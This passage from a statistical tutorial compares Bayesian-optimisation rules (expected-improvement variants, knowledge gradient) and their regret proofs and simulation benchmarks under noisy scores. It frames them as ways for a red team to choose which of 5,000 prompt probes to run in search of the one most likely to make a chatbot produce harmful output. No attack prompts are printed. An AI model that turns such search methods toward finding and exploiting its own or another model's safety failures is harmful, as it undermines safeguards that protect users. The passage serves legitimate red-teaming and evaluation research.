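Some authors also replace the distribution of $f(x)$, and Frazier lists two substitutes: the distribution of the next observed score and that of the next posterior mean. For D, these have standard deviations of 0.283 and 0.141, compared with 0.200 for its true score. Using the next observed score makes a repeat of A the best choice, with an expected improvement of 0.0976, against 0.0915 for C and 0.0712 for D. This version counts a lucky score as an improvement, the error the posterior-mean incumbent was meant to avoid.

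Augmented expected improvement, a rule from 2006, adds a correction for runs that would reveal little. It first picks an "effective best" probe, the tested probe with the highest $\mu_n(x)-c\,\sigma_n(x)$, usually with $c=1$. This favours a probe that the team has measured well over one with a slightly higher but less certain estimate. The rule then calculates plug-in expected improvement against that probe's posterior mean and multiplies the result by

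$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2(x)+\lambda^2}}.$$

The multiplier is near zero when the team already knows a probe's true score much more precisely than one run could measure it. In the example it is 0.26 for C, 0.18 for A and 0.29 for D, which gives values of 0.0145, 0.0103 and 0.0119. C still has the highest value, but D now ranks above repeating A. Letham and colleagues point out that the multiplier isn't derived from any particular goal.

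A correct implementation of the rule applies the multiplier to both terms of the formula. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs Through Bayesian Optimization* (Richter, Friede and Rahnenführer, 2021) uses the rule to choose designs for clinical trials, but its printed formula multiplies only the second term. That version gives D a value of −0.0095, and an average that counts shortfalls as zero cannot be negative.

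### Deriving the generalised rule

Frazier goes back to the thought experiment behind expected improvement and removes only the assumption of exact scores. The team still has one run left and can still report only a probe that it has tested. If it stopped now, it would report the tested probe with the highest posterior mean. After one more run at $x$, it would update every posterior mean and choose again, this time with $x$ among the tested probes. Generalised expected improvement is the average gain from doing so:

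$$\text{GEI}_n(x) = E_n\Big[\max_{i\le n+1}\mu_{n+1}(x_i)-\max_{i\le n}\mu_n(x_i)\;\Big|\;x_{n+1}=x\Big].$$

Scott and colleagues proposed the rule in 2011 as an approximation to the knowledge gradient. Frazier argues that it is better understood as the most natural extension of expected improvement to noisy scores.

The calculation has to account for the fact that one new score can move several posterior means at once. Before the run, the surrogate predicts a score with mean $\mu_n(x)$ and variance $\sigma_n^2(x)+\lambda^2$. Let $Z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the actual score differs from this prediction, so that $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The posterior mean of any probe $x'$ then becomes

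$$\mu_{n+1}(x') = \mu_n(x') + b(x')\,Z, \qquad b(x') = \frac{k_n(x',x)}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2(x)+\lambda^2}},$$

where $k_n(x',x)$ is the posterior covariance between the true scores of $x'$ and $x$. Each probe's estimate is a straight line in $Z$ with slope $b(x')$, and the team will report whichever tested probe has the highest line at the value of $Z$ that occurs.

To average over $Z$, keep only the lines that are highest somewhere and put them in order of slope, $b_1 < b_2 < \dots$. Let $c_j$ be the value of $Z$ at which line $j+1$ overtakes line $j$. Then

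$$\text{GEI}_n(x) = \max\!\Big(\mu_n(x)-\max_{i\le n}\mu_n(x_i),\,0\Big)+\sum_j (b_{j+1}-b_j)\,h(-|c_j|).$$

The first term is zero unless $x$ already has a higher posterior mean than every tested probe. Each term in the sum is the value of being able to switch from one probe to another.

For D, only its own estimate changes, by 0.141 for each unit of $Z$, because D is practically unrelated to A and B. D overtakes A when $Z$ exceeds 0.68, which has a probability of about 25%. The value is $0.141\,h(-0.68) = 0.0209$.

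The estimate for C moves by 0.121 for each unit of $Z$, but a high score for C also raises the estimate for A by 0.045, so C gains only 0.076 on A. C has a 33% chance of overtaking A, but usually by a smaller margin than D does. C's value is 0.0164.

Repeating A would make the team more certain about A, but they would still report A unless its estimate fell below B's. That would require a score at least 1.84 standard deviations below the prediction, which has a probability of about 3%, so the repeat is worth only 0.0010.

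Repeats become more valuable when the leading probes have similar estimates. If B's posterior mean were also 0.396 and nothing else changed, repeating A would be worth 0.030, more than running D. Running C would be worth even more, 0.035, because its score would help the team decide between A and B and also give the team another probe to report.

Without noise ($\lambda=0$), the rule becomes ordinary expected improvement. The posterior mean of each tested probe equals its true score, and further runs cannot change it. After the new run, $\mu_{n+1}(x)=f(x)$, so the gain in the best estimate is $\max(f(x),f_n^*)-f_n^*=\max(f(x)-f_n^*,\,0)$.

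### Allowing the team to report an untested probe

The knowledge gradient removes the requirement that the reported probe must be tested. It values a run by the expected rise in the highest posterior mean in the whole pool:

$$\text{KG}_n(x)=E_n\Big[\max_{x'}\mu_{n+1}(x')-\max_{x'}\mu_n(x')\;\Big|\;x_{n+1}=x\Big].$$

The knowledge gradient needs no special treatment of noise because its definition uses posterior means throughout. *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs* (2009) developed it for a finite list of alternatives with related average rewards, which is close to a pool of probes. The team can use the same straight-line calculation, but with a line for each of the 5,000 probes instead of only the tested ones. Frazier notes that this becomes burdensome when the lines come from a grid of points over a continuous space of many dimensions, but a fixed pool needs no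 grid.

In the example, the knowledge gradient is 0.0209 for D, 0.0166 for C and 0.0048 for a repeat of A. The repeat is worth almost five times as much as under the generalised rule because, if A turned out to be a fluke, the team could report C or D based on its prediction alone. Both would be better alternatives than B.

The difference can be much larger in a real pool. If D had 300 untested neighbours, as in the earlier example, the knowledge gradient would include the chance that a high score for D raises one of their predictions above D's own. The generalised rule leaves out that chance because it allows only tested probes to be reported. That restriction suits a red team that needs a transcript for its report, but the team might have enough budget left to test the neighbour later.

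### Comparing uncertain true scores

Another approach keeps the original definition of improvement and treats the incumbent's true score as uncertain. Zhou, Ma and Blaschko (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, let $x^+$ be the tested probe with the highest posterior mean and calculate the average of $\max(f(x)-f(x^+),\,0)$. The difference between the two true scores is normal, with variance

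$$\tilde\sigma^2(x)=\sigma_n^2(x)+\sigma_n^2(x^+)-2k_n(x,x^+).$$

The integral has the same form as before, so the corrected rule is

$$\tilde\sigma(x)\;h\!\left(\frac{\mu_n(x)-\mu_n(x^+)}{\tilde\sigma(x)}\right).$$

Without noise, $x^+$ has no uncertainty and the formula becomes ordinary expected improvement. Zhou and colleagues argue that the more general formula should replace the ordinary one in software, tutorials and textbooks.

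The correction removes the inconsistency in the plug-in rule. Repeating A now has a value of exactly zero, because A's true score cannot be higher than itself. The close paraphrase's value falls from 0.0571 to 0.0083. C has a value of 0.0514 and D has 0.0570, so the rule chooses D. The posterior correlation between C and A is 0.48, so C's score tends to be high when A's is high and is less likely to exceed it by much. This reduces C's value but not D's.

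However, a value of zero for repeating A is also questionable, since another run could show that A is not the best probe to report. The formula gives 0.0265 for repeating B, so a team following it might recheck the runner-up but would never recheck the leader. The generalised rule, by contrast, gives both repeats the same value in this example.

Letham and colleagues allow any tested probe to be the best one. They designed their rule for randomised experiments on internet services, where results are often very noisy. Their noisy expected improvement averages the ordinary formula over the possible true scores of all the tested probes:

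$$\text{NEI}_n(x)=\int \text{EI}\big(x\mid f(X)\big)\;p\big(f(X)\mid y\big)\,df(X).$$

A computer approximates the integral by drawing many plausible sets of true scores. For each set, it treats the scores as exact, refits the surrogate and calculates ordinary expected improvement. One draw might put A at 0.50 and B at 0.20, which gives the earlier values of 0.034 for C and 0.017 for D. Another might put both at 0.30, which gives 0.063 for C and 0.080 for D. Averaged over all possible draws, the values are 0.0425 for C and 0.0450 for D. These are lower than the corrected values because a candidate must beat both A and B. Teams that run several probes in parallel can use the same method by also drawing plausible scores for the runs still in progress.

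Under this rule, repeating any tested probe, including A or B, has zero value. In each draw, the maximum already includes the true scores of all tested probes, so running one of them again cannot raise it.

### Why the choices differ

The values from all the rules, using the best tested posterior mean for the plug-in rule, are:

| Rule | C | A again | D | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in expected improvement | 0.0564 | 0.0563 | 0.0408 | C |
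| Augmented expected improvement | 0.0145 | 0.0103 | 0.0119 | C |
| Generalised expected improvement | 0.0164 | 0.0010 | 0.0209 | D |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.0166 | 0.0048 | 0.0209 | D |
| Corrected expected improvement | 0.0514 | 0 | 0.0570 | D |
| Noisy expected improvement | 0.0425 | 0 | 0.0450 | D |

The numbers can be compared only within a row, because each rule measures something different. The rules that choose D all account for the relationship between C and A, while the two that choose C treat A's estimate as fixed.

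The plug-in rule becomes the generalised rule in two steps. The first replaces the uncertainty about each true score with the amount by which one noisy run could move its estimate. This lowers the values to 0.0333 for C, 0.0324 for A and 0.0209 for D, without changing their order. The second step lets the estimates for A and B move too. D's value stays the same, C's falls by half and A's almost disappears, which puts D ahead of C and changes the choice.

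The first step matters more when some probes are noisier than others. Suppose a single score for D had a noise standard deviation of 2, ten times that of the other probes. One run of D would then reveal almost nothing about its true score, so the generalised rule would give D a value of practically zero and choose C. The corrected rule and noisy expected improvement would still give D 0.0570 and 0.0450, because both formulas measure how much worse D's true score might be than the incumbent's and leave out the noise in the next run.

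### How natural is the generalisation?

Frazier argues that the generalised rule follows from the original assumptions with only one change, whereas earlier repairs altered the formula without deriving it from a decision problem. This is a good argument against the plug-in and augmented rules. It is weaker against noisy expected improvement, which Letham and colleagues also derive from a stated goal and which also becomes ordinary expected improvement when scores are exact.

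The two derivations define success differently. Letham and colleagues use the highest true score among the tested probes, which has an expected value of 0.423 for A and B in the example. The generalised rule uses the expected true score of the one probe the team would report, which is 0.396 for A. The difference of 0.027 is the expected score lost by not knowing which probe has the higher true score. A team that has to name one probe when its budget runs out should use the generalised rule. Letham and colleagues' measure suits a team that will pass all its tested probes to someone with enough resources to identify the worst one.

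Noise also makes it harder to justify reporting only tested probes. When scores are exact, a cautious team has good reason to report a tested probe because it knows that probe's true score. Frazier notes, when introducing the knowledge gradient, that any reported answer has an uncertain value when evaluations are noisy. After one run of A, the standard deviation for its true score is 0.141, not far below the 0.181 for C, which the team has never run.

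When the noise is very large, new scores barely change any estimate, so the sum in the generalised rule approaches zero and only its first term remains. With the restriction kept, the rule will then run an untested probe with a high posterior mean just to make it eligible for the report, even if the run provides no information. The knowledge gradient would give that run no value. For a red team the first term may still make sense, because one run at least produces a transcript, though a single transcript is weak evidence of how harmful the probe is on average.

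Frazier's derivation also assumes that the team cares only about the average true score of its final choice, not how uncertain that score is. Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the rules that minimise an upper bound on regret. In a search for the highest score, they set the incumbent optimistically, to the largest value of $\mu_n(x)+c\,\sigma_n(x)$ over all probes, and make the final choice cautiously, picking the tested probe with the largest $\mu_n(x)-d\,\sigma_n(x)$. They argue that the final choice calls for more caution because the team has to act on it, whereas search runs are only experiments. The bound sets the values of $c$ and $d$. With $c=1$, the incumbent in the example would be 0.543, from C, and expected improvement would still choose C.

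If the team wants a cautious final choice, it can replace each posterior mean in the generalised rule's definition with $\mu-d\,\sigma$. With $d=1$, repeating A is worth 0.026, C 0.024 and D 0.021. Repeating A becomes the best use of the last run because it reduces uncertainty about the probe the team will most likely report.

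## What convergence proofs guarantee when scores are noisy

The rules in the four-probe example all measure only the value of the next run. To learn how a rule performs over a whole search, researchers prove limits on its regret, which is how far the true scores of its choices fall short of the best in the pool. Most of the proofs for noisy scores concern plug-in expected improvement, and their guarantees are much weaker for a search of 200 runs than for a very long one.

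### Two ways to count regret

Let $x^*$ be the most harmful probe in the pool. Simple regret is the gap between $f(x^*)$ and the true score of the one probe the team reports. Cumulative regret adds up the gaps for all $T$ runs:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x^*)-f(x_t)\big).$$

*Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses the standard term "no regret" for an algorithm whose average regret, $R_T/T$, tends to zero. The total regret, $R_T$, may still grow without bound, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of runs, $T$.

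Suppose one team runs 200 different probes, of which one is $x^*$ and the others each fall 0.4 short of it. If the team correctly reports $x^*$, its simple regret is zero, but its cumulative regret is 79.6. Another team runs one probe that falls 0.05 short 200 times. Its cumulative regret is 10, but its simple regret is 0.05. Simple regret is the right measure for a team looking for the single worst probe.

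Cumulative regret suits a search in which every failure counts. With yes-or-no scores, it is how many more failures the team could have expected if it had run $x^*$ every time. It doesn't measure variety, since running $x^*$ 200 times would bring it to zero, so a team that wants many different failures needs another measure.

A bound on cumulative regret also bounds simple regret, because a team that reported one of its runs at random would have an expected simple regret of $R_T/T$. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, notes this link but adds that cumulative regret measures a loss that a searcher who wants one good answer does not incur.

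### What is known for exact scores

*Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (Vazquez and Bect, 2007) proves that, with a fixed kernel, expected improvement eventually evaluates points arbitrarily close to every point in a continuous search space. It therefore gets close to the maximum eventually, but the proof gives no rate of convergence. The result adds little for a finite pool of 5,000 probes, because running each probe once would find the maximum if scores were exact.

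Bull added a convergence rate for the Gaussian kernel and the smoother Matérn kernels: simple regret after $n$ runs in $d$ dimensions is at most a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. Halving that bound takes four times as many runs in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Bull also showed that an evenly spread set of runs, fixed before seeing any scores, achieves the best worst-case rate possible for any method with a Matérn kernel. Rates of this kind therefore can't show that expected improvement makes good use of the scores.

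Bull's other main result, more worrying in practice, is that the search may never find the maximum if the team fits the kernel's variance by maximum likelihood, as many do. The fitted variance is a measure of the function's total variation divided by the number of scores, $n$. That measure is bounded for any one function in the class Bull studied, so the fitted variance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The posterior standard deviations shrink with it, and unexplored regions soon appear to have almost no chance of beating the incumbent.

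Bull's counterexample is constant over some regions, which is almost never true of a draw from the Gaussian process. A pool with hundreds of harmless probes that all score 0 could closely resemble it. The proposed repair is to stop dividing by $n$ and to choose probes at random as long as all scores so far are equal.

These results concern simple regret. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on cumulative regret for exact scores. It analyses expected improvement as most software runs it, with a small positive number, called a nugget, added to the diagonal of $K$ to avoid numerical errors. The nugget appears in the formulas where the noise variance $\lambda^2$ would. With a Gaussian kernel, cumulative regret then grows no faster than $T^{1/2}(\log T)^{(d+2)/2}$. Without a nugget, the question remains open because the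 proof needs the expected improvement of a tested probe to be positive, and it is exactly zero.

### Early proofs changed the rule

The first regret bounds for noisy scores came from altered versions of expected improvement. Ziyu Wang and Nando de Freitas (2014) measured improvement against the best posterior mean anywhere in the search space and added extra parameters to the formula. Vu Nguyen and colleagues (2017) used the best raw score, but stopped the search once expected improvement fell below a threshold. Their regret bound goes to infinity as the threshold approaches zero, and it isn't clear that the search has found a good answer when it stops. Hung Tran-The and colleagues (2022) used the best posterior mean among tested probes, with control parameters that can grow without limit. They also bounded a sum of simple regrets instead of the usual cumulative regret.

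Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of Noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, identify a gap in the 2017 argument, which assumes without justification that the posterior standard deviation at $x^*$ shrinks as fast as it does at the probes the search runs.

Zhou and colleagues extend the same step to bound the regret of their corrected rule when the noise variance differs between probes but is known. They state that each probe's posterior variance, summed over the whole search, stays below a slowly growing limit. This cannot hold in general, because if a search ran only A, D's variance would stay at 0.04 and its sum would grow in proportion to the number of runs. Their regret bound is therefore not established. A valid proof would have to show that the corrected rule keeps running probes near $x^*$.

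### A rate for the best raw score

In the January 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues left the rule unchanged and used the best raw score as the incumbent. With a Gaussian kernel, they proved that their measure of error after $t$ runs is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$t^{-1/2}(\log t)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

For a Matérn kernel, the main factor is $t^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$.

The proof starts from the fact that the best raw score never falls. The range of true scores and the likely size of the noise limit its total rise, so most runs late in a long search raise it very little. On such a run, the chosen probe's expected improvement is at most a small amount plus a term proportional to its posterior standard deviation. The posterior standard deviations of the chosen probes also shrink over time, because each run of an uncertain probe provides information about its neighbours and the total information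 available is limited. The expected improvement of $x^*$ is no higher than the chosen probe's, because the search chooses the probe with the highest expected improvement. A low expected improvement at $x^*$ makes it unlikely that $x^*$ is far above the incumbent.

The weakness is that error is measured as $f(x^*)$ minus the best raw score, and noise can raise that score enough to bring the error to zero or below. Suppose $x^*$ has a true score of 0.7, and a team spends all 200 runs on a probe with a true score of 0.3. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 99% chance that at least one raw score exceeds 0.7. The error would then be below zero even though the team had never run a probe nearly as harmful as $x^*$.

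The constants are large too. If the prior standard deviation of the true scores is 1, the theorem's improved version at 90% confidence includes a term of about 1,200 times a posterior standard deviation. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, a probe with no related neighbours would need about 1.4 million runs to bring this term down to 1.

### Average regret under the three incumbents

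The August 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues covers cumulative regret, again without changing the rule. It gives these results for the Gaussian kernel:

| Incumbent | Limit on cumulative regret, up to a constant | Does average regret vanish? |
|---|---|---|
| Best posterior mean anywhere | $T^{3/4}(\log T)^{(d+2)/2}$ | Yes |
| Best posterior mean among tested probes | $T^{3/4}(\log T)^{(d+3)/2}$ | Yes |
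| Best raw score | The same as the row above, or else a limit only on the January paper's error | Not guaranteed |

For a Matérn kernel, the main factor for both posterior means is $T^{(3\nu+2d)/(4\nu+2d)}$. Its exponent is always below 1, so average regret still vanishes.

The proof for the posterior means first establishes a lower bound on expected improvement. Because scores are noisy, a probe that has been run $t$ times still has a posterior standard deviation of at least a constant divided by $\sqrt t$. The probe that sets the incumbent always has an expected improvement of about 0.4 times its posterior standard deviation. The chosen probe must have at least as much expected improvement, so its posterior mean cannot be too many standard deviations below the incumbent.

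The proof then compares the chosen probe with $x^*$. If the chosen probe's true score is far below $f(x^*)$, then $x^*$ probably has the higher posterior mean, and the search would choose the lower-scoring probe only if its score was more uncertain. With high probability, the regret of each run is therefore at most a multiple of the chosen probe's posterior standard deviation, plus a multiple of any predicted gain over the incumbent. Over the search, the sum of the standard deviations grows slowly because information is limited, and the sum of the predicted gains grows slowly because true scores have a limited range.

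This comparison can fail on any run, and making failure rarer requires larger multiples. In earlier proofs, the probability of failure typically falls like $1/t^2$, which would make the multiples too large here. Wang and colleagues let it fall more slowly, like $t^{-1/4}$ for the Gaussian kernel. Failures then add about $T^{3/4}$ to the total, and the rest of the bound grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

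The lower bound on expected improvement comes from the plug-in formula's inconsistent treatment of the incumbent. This inconsistency makes the formula overvalue repeats of the leading probe, which keeps the search from abandoning a good probe. The corrected rule and noisy expected improvement give these repeats no value, and the generalised rule may give them very little, so the August proof does not apply to any of these three rules.

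The proof fails when the incumbent is the best raw score, because one lucky result can raise the incumbent above $f(x^*)$, and it never comes down. As the surrogate becomes more certain, its predicted score for every probe falls below the incumbent, and the choice of probe depends almost entirely on uncertainty. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the search then moves too quickly towards pure exploration, whose average regret does not vanish.

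This problem is common. Each run of $x^*$ has a 50% chance of scoring above $f(x^*)$, so five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one such score. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so any search that goes on long enough will eventually produce one, whichever probes it runs. In the long run, only the weaker half of the either-or result applies, and a score inflated by noise can satisfy it.

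Wang and colleagues recommend using the highest posterior mean among tested probes as the incumbent, because finding the highest over a continuous space can take a lot of computation. With a pool of 5,000 probes, the team computes every posterior mean anyway, so it can use the highest across the whole pool, which has a slightly better bound. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, about 2.3 at 200 runs, but they are upper limits, so actual performance may not differ.

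### What the proofs assume

Both 2025 proofs assume that the true scores are a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the surrogate uses, with a known kernel. They also assume a limit on how quickly the true score can change between nearby points. The errors must be independent and Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.

All of these assumptions are doubtful in red-teaming. A team usually fits the kernel to its scores, and Bull's counterexample shows that fitting can prevent convergence even without noise. When a language model accepts one wording and refuses a close paraphrase, the true score jumps between neighbouring points.

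The guarantee also depends on treating the true scores as a random draw from a Gaussian process. A team testing one chatbot might prefer a guarantee for any fixed function that is smooth enough, which is the setting of Bull's rates and the 2026 proof for exact scores. Wang and colleagues could not extend the August result to that setting, because the best available limits on the surrogate's prediction error widen as runs accumulate, and the resulting regret bound does not grow more slowly than $T$. Bull's results generally do not cover random draws from a Gaussian process, since these tend to fall outside the class of functions he considers.

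### What the bound gives at 200 runs

Dividing the August limit by $T$ gives a limit on average regret. For the Gaussian kernel in two dimensions, with the best posterior mean anywhere as the incumbent, it behaves like $T^{-1/4}(\ln T)^2$ if we ignore constants:

| Runs | $T^{-1/4}(\ln T)^2$ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 |
| 3,000 | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.5 |
| 100,000 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0 |

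The expression peaks at $\ln T = 8$, or about 3,000 runs, and falls back to its value at 200 runs only after about 100,000 runs. In ten dimensions, it peaks at about 26 billion runs. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ in ten dimensions, halving the main factor takes 4,096 times as many runs.

The constants weaken the result further. At 90% confidence in two dimensions, one term of the August bound exceeds the largest possible average regret until about 25 million runs, even with the other settings at their most favourable. For a budget of 200 runs, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing beyond the fact that regret cannot exceed the range of true scores.

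Actual regret can be far below a loose bound. Wang and colleagues also tested the method under ideal conditions, using exact scores on two-dimensional functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a known Gaussian kernel. Average regret fell from 0.60 at the first run to between 0.04 and 0.10 after 200 runs, depending on the nugget.

### Wrong models and biased judges

None of these proofs covers unmodified expected improvement when scores are noisy and the kernel is wrong. In the closest results, Bull's repaired method allows fitted parameters but needs exact scores, while Wang and de Freitas allow both noise and unknown kernel parameters but modify expected improvement.

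Biased scores are easier to analyse. *Gaussian Process Bandits with Paired Auxiliary Observations* (2026) studies a different rule from expected improvement, which runs the probe that maximises the posterior mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. In its proof, a fixed estimation error adds a constant to the upper bound on each run's regret, and more runs do not remove it.

A similar argument applies to a biased judge, whichever rule the team uses. Let $h(x)$ be the real harm of a probe and $b(x)$ the judge's average error on it, so that the search sees noisy versions of $f(x) = h(x)+b(x)$. If $x_h$ is the probe with the greatest real harm, then for any other probe $x$

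$$h(x_h)-h(x) = \big(f(x_h)-f(x)\big)+\big(b(x)-b(x_h)\big).$$

The first bracket is at most the ordinary regret of $x$, which a good search can reduce. The second bracket depends only on the judge, and it is zero if the judge is equally strict about every probe, because the two errors cancel. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge's average errors on two equally unsafe models differed by 0.14. If a judge's errors on two probes differed by that much, a search with no regret on the judge's scores could still choose a probe whose real failure rate was 0.14 below the highest in the pool.

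## Simulation experiments that compare the methods under noise

The convergence proofs guarantee almost nothing for a search of 200 runs, so most of the evidence about budgets of that size comes from simulations. Researchers take a mathematical function whose best point they know, add random noise to every value the search receives, and then use the true value of the point it chose to calculate the exact regret. They can't do this for a real chatbot without running all 5,000 probes many times to find the true score of the worst one.

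Most of these studies use the same few test functions. Branin has two dimensions and three equally good optima. Hartmann, usually in six dimensions, has several local optima that can trap a search. Rosenbrock has a long, curved valley that is easy to find but hard to follow to its lowest point. Most of the studies minimise rather than maximise, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

### How the studies measure success and how much noise they add

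Some studies judge a search by the best point it tested, and others by the point it would recommend. These are the same point when scores are exact, but under noise their true scores can differ widely. Suppose a team runs 50 unrelated probes once each. The true scores average 0.3, and both the true scores and the noise have a standard deviation of 0.2. The most harmful probe will have a true score of about 0.75 on average, but the probe with the highest posterior mean will average only 0.62. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) finds that measures of this kind can lead to incompatible conclusions about the same algorithm.

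Four studies test rules from the four-probe example or close relatives of them. Letham and colleagues tested noisy expected improvement, Zhou and colleagues tested their corrected rule, and Wang and colleagues (August 2025) tested the three plug-in incumbents. In *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Wu and Frazier (2016) tested a version of the knowledge gradient that they had extended to choose several points at a time.

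| Study | Functions (dimensions) | Noise standard deviation | Runs per search | Repeats | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letham and colleagues | Branin (2), Hartmann (6) and two others (2), all with constraints | 5 on Branin, 0.2 on Hartmann | 50, in batches of 5 | 100 | Mainly the best point tested |
| Wu and Frazier | Branin (2), Rosenbrock (3), Ackley (5), Hartmann (6) | 0.5 | Batches of 4 | 100 in the noise-free version | The point recommended |
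| Zhou and colleagues | Hartmann (3), Levy (4), Powell (5), Griewank (6) | Up to 10% or 15% of the function's range | 150 | 15 | The tested point with the best posterior mean |
| Wang and colleagues | Branin, Styblinski–Tang, Camel and Schwefel (2), Rosenbrock (4), Hartmann (6) | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, after rescaling | 500, plus 10 starting runs per dimension | 100 | Average regret over all runs |

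The noise levels are hard to compare directly because the functions have such different scales, but they can be compared relative to each function's spread. The rescaling constants used by Wang and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 52 for Branin's values and about 0.38 for those of the six-dimensional Hartmann function. The noise was therefore about a tenth of the spread in the Branin test by Letham and colleagues, about half in their Hartmann test, and about 1.3 times the spread in Wu and Frazier's Hartmann test. In the four-probe example, the noise was equal to the spread. Wu and Frazier's Rosenbrock function has a range of more than 7,000, so noise of 0.5 makes no difference until the search is already very close to the optimum.

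Even in the noisiest Hartmann test, with noise of 0.5, a single run near the optimum would stand out clearly. The function's best value is about eight standard deviations from its average, and that gap is six times the noise. By contrast, a red team whose probes draw a harmful output 5% of the time on average, and 50% of the time for the worst probe, could not count on one yes-or-no rating to reveal that probe.

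### An early win for a rule based on information

In 2008, Emmanuel Vazquez and colleagues compared how fast several rules converged when noise was added to the evaluations. IAGO (Informational Approach to Global Optimization) performed best. *Sequential search strategies based on kriging* (Vazquez, 2015) explains that IAGO chooses runs to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, of the optimum's location. (Kriging is another name for Gaussian process regression.) If four probes are equally likely to be the worst, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. IAGO picks the run expected to reduce the entropy most, which *An informational approach to the global optimization of expensive-to-evaluate functions* (Villemonteix, Vazquez and Walter) computes by simulating many plausible functions from the surrogate.

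IAGO converged faster than expected improvement and several noise-adapted versions of it. Letham and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that plug-in expected improvement converges slowly when it measures improvement against the posterior mean. But three of the four people who ran the comparison had invented IAGO, and later results for information-based rules like IAGO are mixed. When Letham and colleagues tested a newer one, predictive entropy search, it tied with noisy expected improvement on one function and did worse than even plug-in expected improvement on the other three.

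Earlier tests of predictive entropy search were more favourable, but they used little or no noise. On Hartmann, for example, the noise standard deviation was 0.03, compared with 0.2 here. The new tests also required five choices at a time. Letham and colleagues could not isolate the cause, because the rule relies on several complicated approximations.

### The ten-rule benchmark

In the broadest comparison, from 2013, Victor Picheny, Tobias Wagner and David Ginsbourger tested ten rules while varying the noise, budget, number of starting runs and kernel. No rule was best in every setting. The three most intuitive rules did poorly, and two specialised ones were the most robust on average. Letham and colleagues name augmented expected improvement and the knowledge gradient as the best performers.

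For the knowledge gradient, the benchmark used the 2011 approximation that Frazier presents as generalised expected improvement, so it is the most direct test of the tutorial's rule among these studies. The result is more credible because the testers had no stake in it. Picheny and Ginsbourger had helped to develop a competing rule based on quantiles, which was not one of the two that performed best.

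Four sample runs on a two-dimensional function, with noise at the 50% level, illustrate why the winners did well. The quantile rule placed almost all its evaluations in one cluster and explored too little. Reinterpolation explored widely but never found the valley that contained the optimum. SLDS-LMU's *Optimization in Machine Learning* describes reinterpolation as cleaning the noise from the model and then applying an ordinary acquisition function. It treats the cleaned predictions as exact, so it never evaluates the same point twice. The approximate knowledge gradient and augmented expected improvement both explored widely and identified the right region. These are only single runs, although Picheny and colleagues considered them fairly typical.

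The kernel and the number of starting runs made little difference. The placement of the starting runs can still matter when they use up much of the budget. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) tested searches with only two batches of 24 runs, on Ackley with a noise standard deviation of 2 and on versions of Hartmann with 0.5. Over 100 repeats, random starting points gave the worst results throughout. A method that chose the first batch partly to help fit the surrogate gave the best or second-best results. A red team that sends its probes to human raters in two large rounds faces a similar choice about its first round.

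### The highest raw score is a poor incumbent

Wang and colleagues tested their theory by changing only the incumbent. With noise of 0.001, the best raw score did about as well as the two posterior means. As the noise increased, the best raw score did noticeably worse, especially on functions that were more complex or had more dimensions. With either posterior mean, average regret fell towards zero on most functions.

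The highest noise level tested, 0.1, is only a tenth of the spread of each function. Even so, on Rosenbrock the best raw score from the 40 starting runs was already better than the true optimum, before expected improvement had chosen any points. Rosenbrock is especially prone to this because its optimum is only about one standard deviation from its average value, and many points have values close to the optimum. A pool of probes would behave the same way if dozens of them were almost as harmful as the worst. If one probe were far more harmful than the rest, noise would be less likely to push an ordinary probe's score past the worst probe's true score.

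These tests support using a posterior mean as the incumbent in plug-in expected improvement. However, they measured average regret, not the quality of the final recommendation. A team that used the raw score only to guide its search could still report the probe with the best posterior mean.

### Accounting for an uncertain incumbent

Letham and colleagues compared noisy expected improvement with the plug-in rule that uses a posterior mean, running both with the same surrogate and optimisation software. Each search began with five evenly spread points and continued with nine batches of five. Noisy expected improvement found better points with fewer runs on all four functions. The plug-in rule often chose clumps of nearly identical points. Clumping could help a team decide which point to recommend, so Letham and colleagues also compared the recommended points, and noisy expected improvement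 did better there too.

They attribute the whole difference to better handling of noise, since the two methods are identical when there is no noise. But the test also included noisy constraints, limits that an acceptable point must satisfy. The clumps formed where the objective looked good and the plug-in rule's predictions left it uncertain whether the constraints held. A search for the most harmful probe usually has no such constraint, so the advantage might be smaller there.

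Small details of the plug-in rule also affected the results. Spearmint, a widely used program, did worse than the researchers' own plug-in version. Spearmint required 99% confidence that the incumbent satisfied each constraint, and when no point qualified, it ignored the objective.

Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison without constraints. Their corrected rule beat the plug-in rule on all four functions, although probability of improvement with a similar correction did slightly better on Powell. As they raised the noise step by step on Griewank, every method got worse, but the corrected rule kept its advantage over the plug-in rule. With 15 repeats per function, small differences between methods could be due to chance. A separate test on 30 functions drawn from a Gaussian process, with noise at 0.16 times the prior standard deviation, also favoured the corrected rule (p = 0.013).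 In that test the surrogate had exactly the right kernel.

The corrected rule takes much less computation than noisy expected improvement, but the difference hardly matters for red-teaming. Letham and colleagues needed about ten seconds to choose each point with noisy expected improvement, and a person takes longer than that to rate a long conversation.

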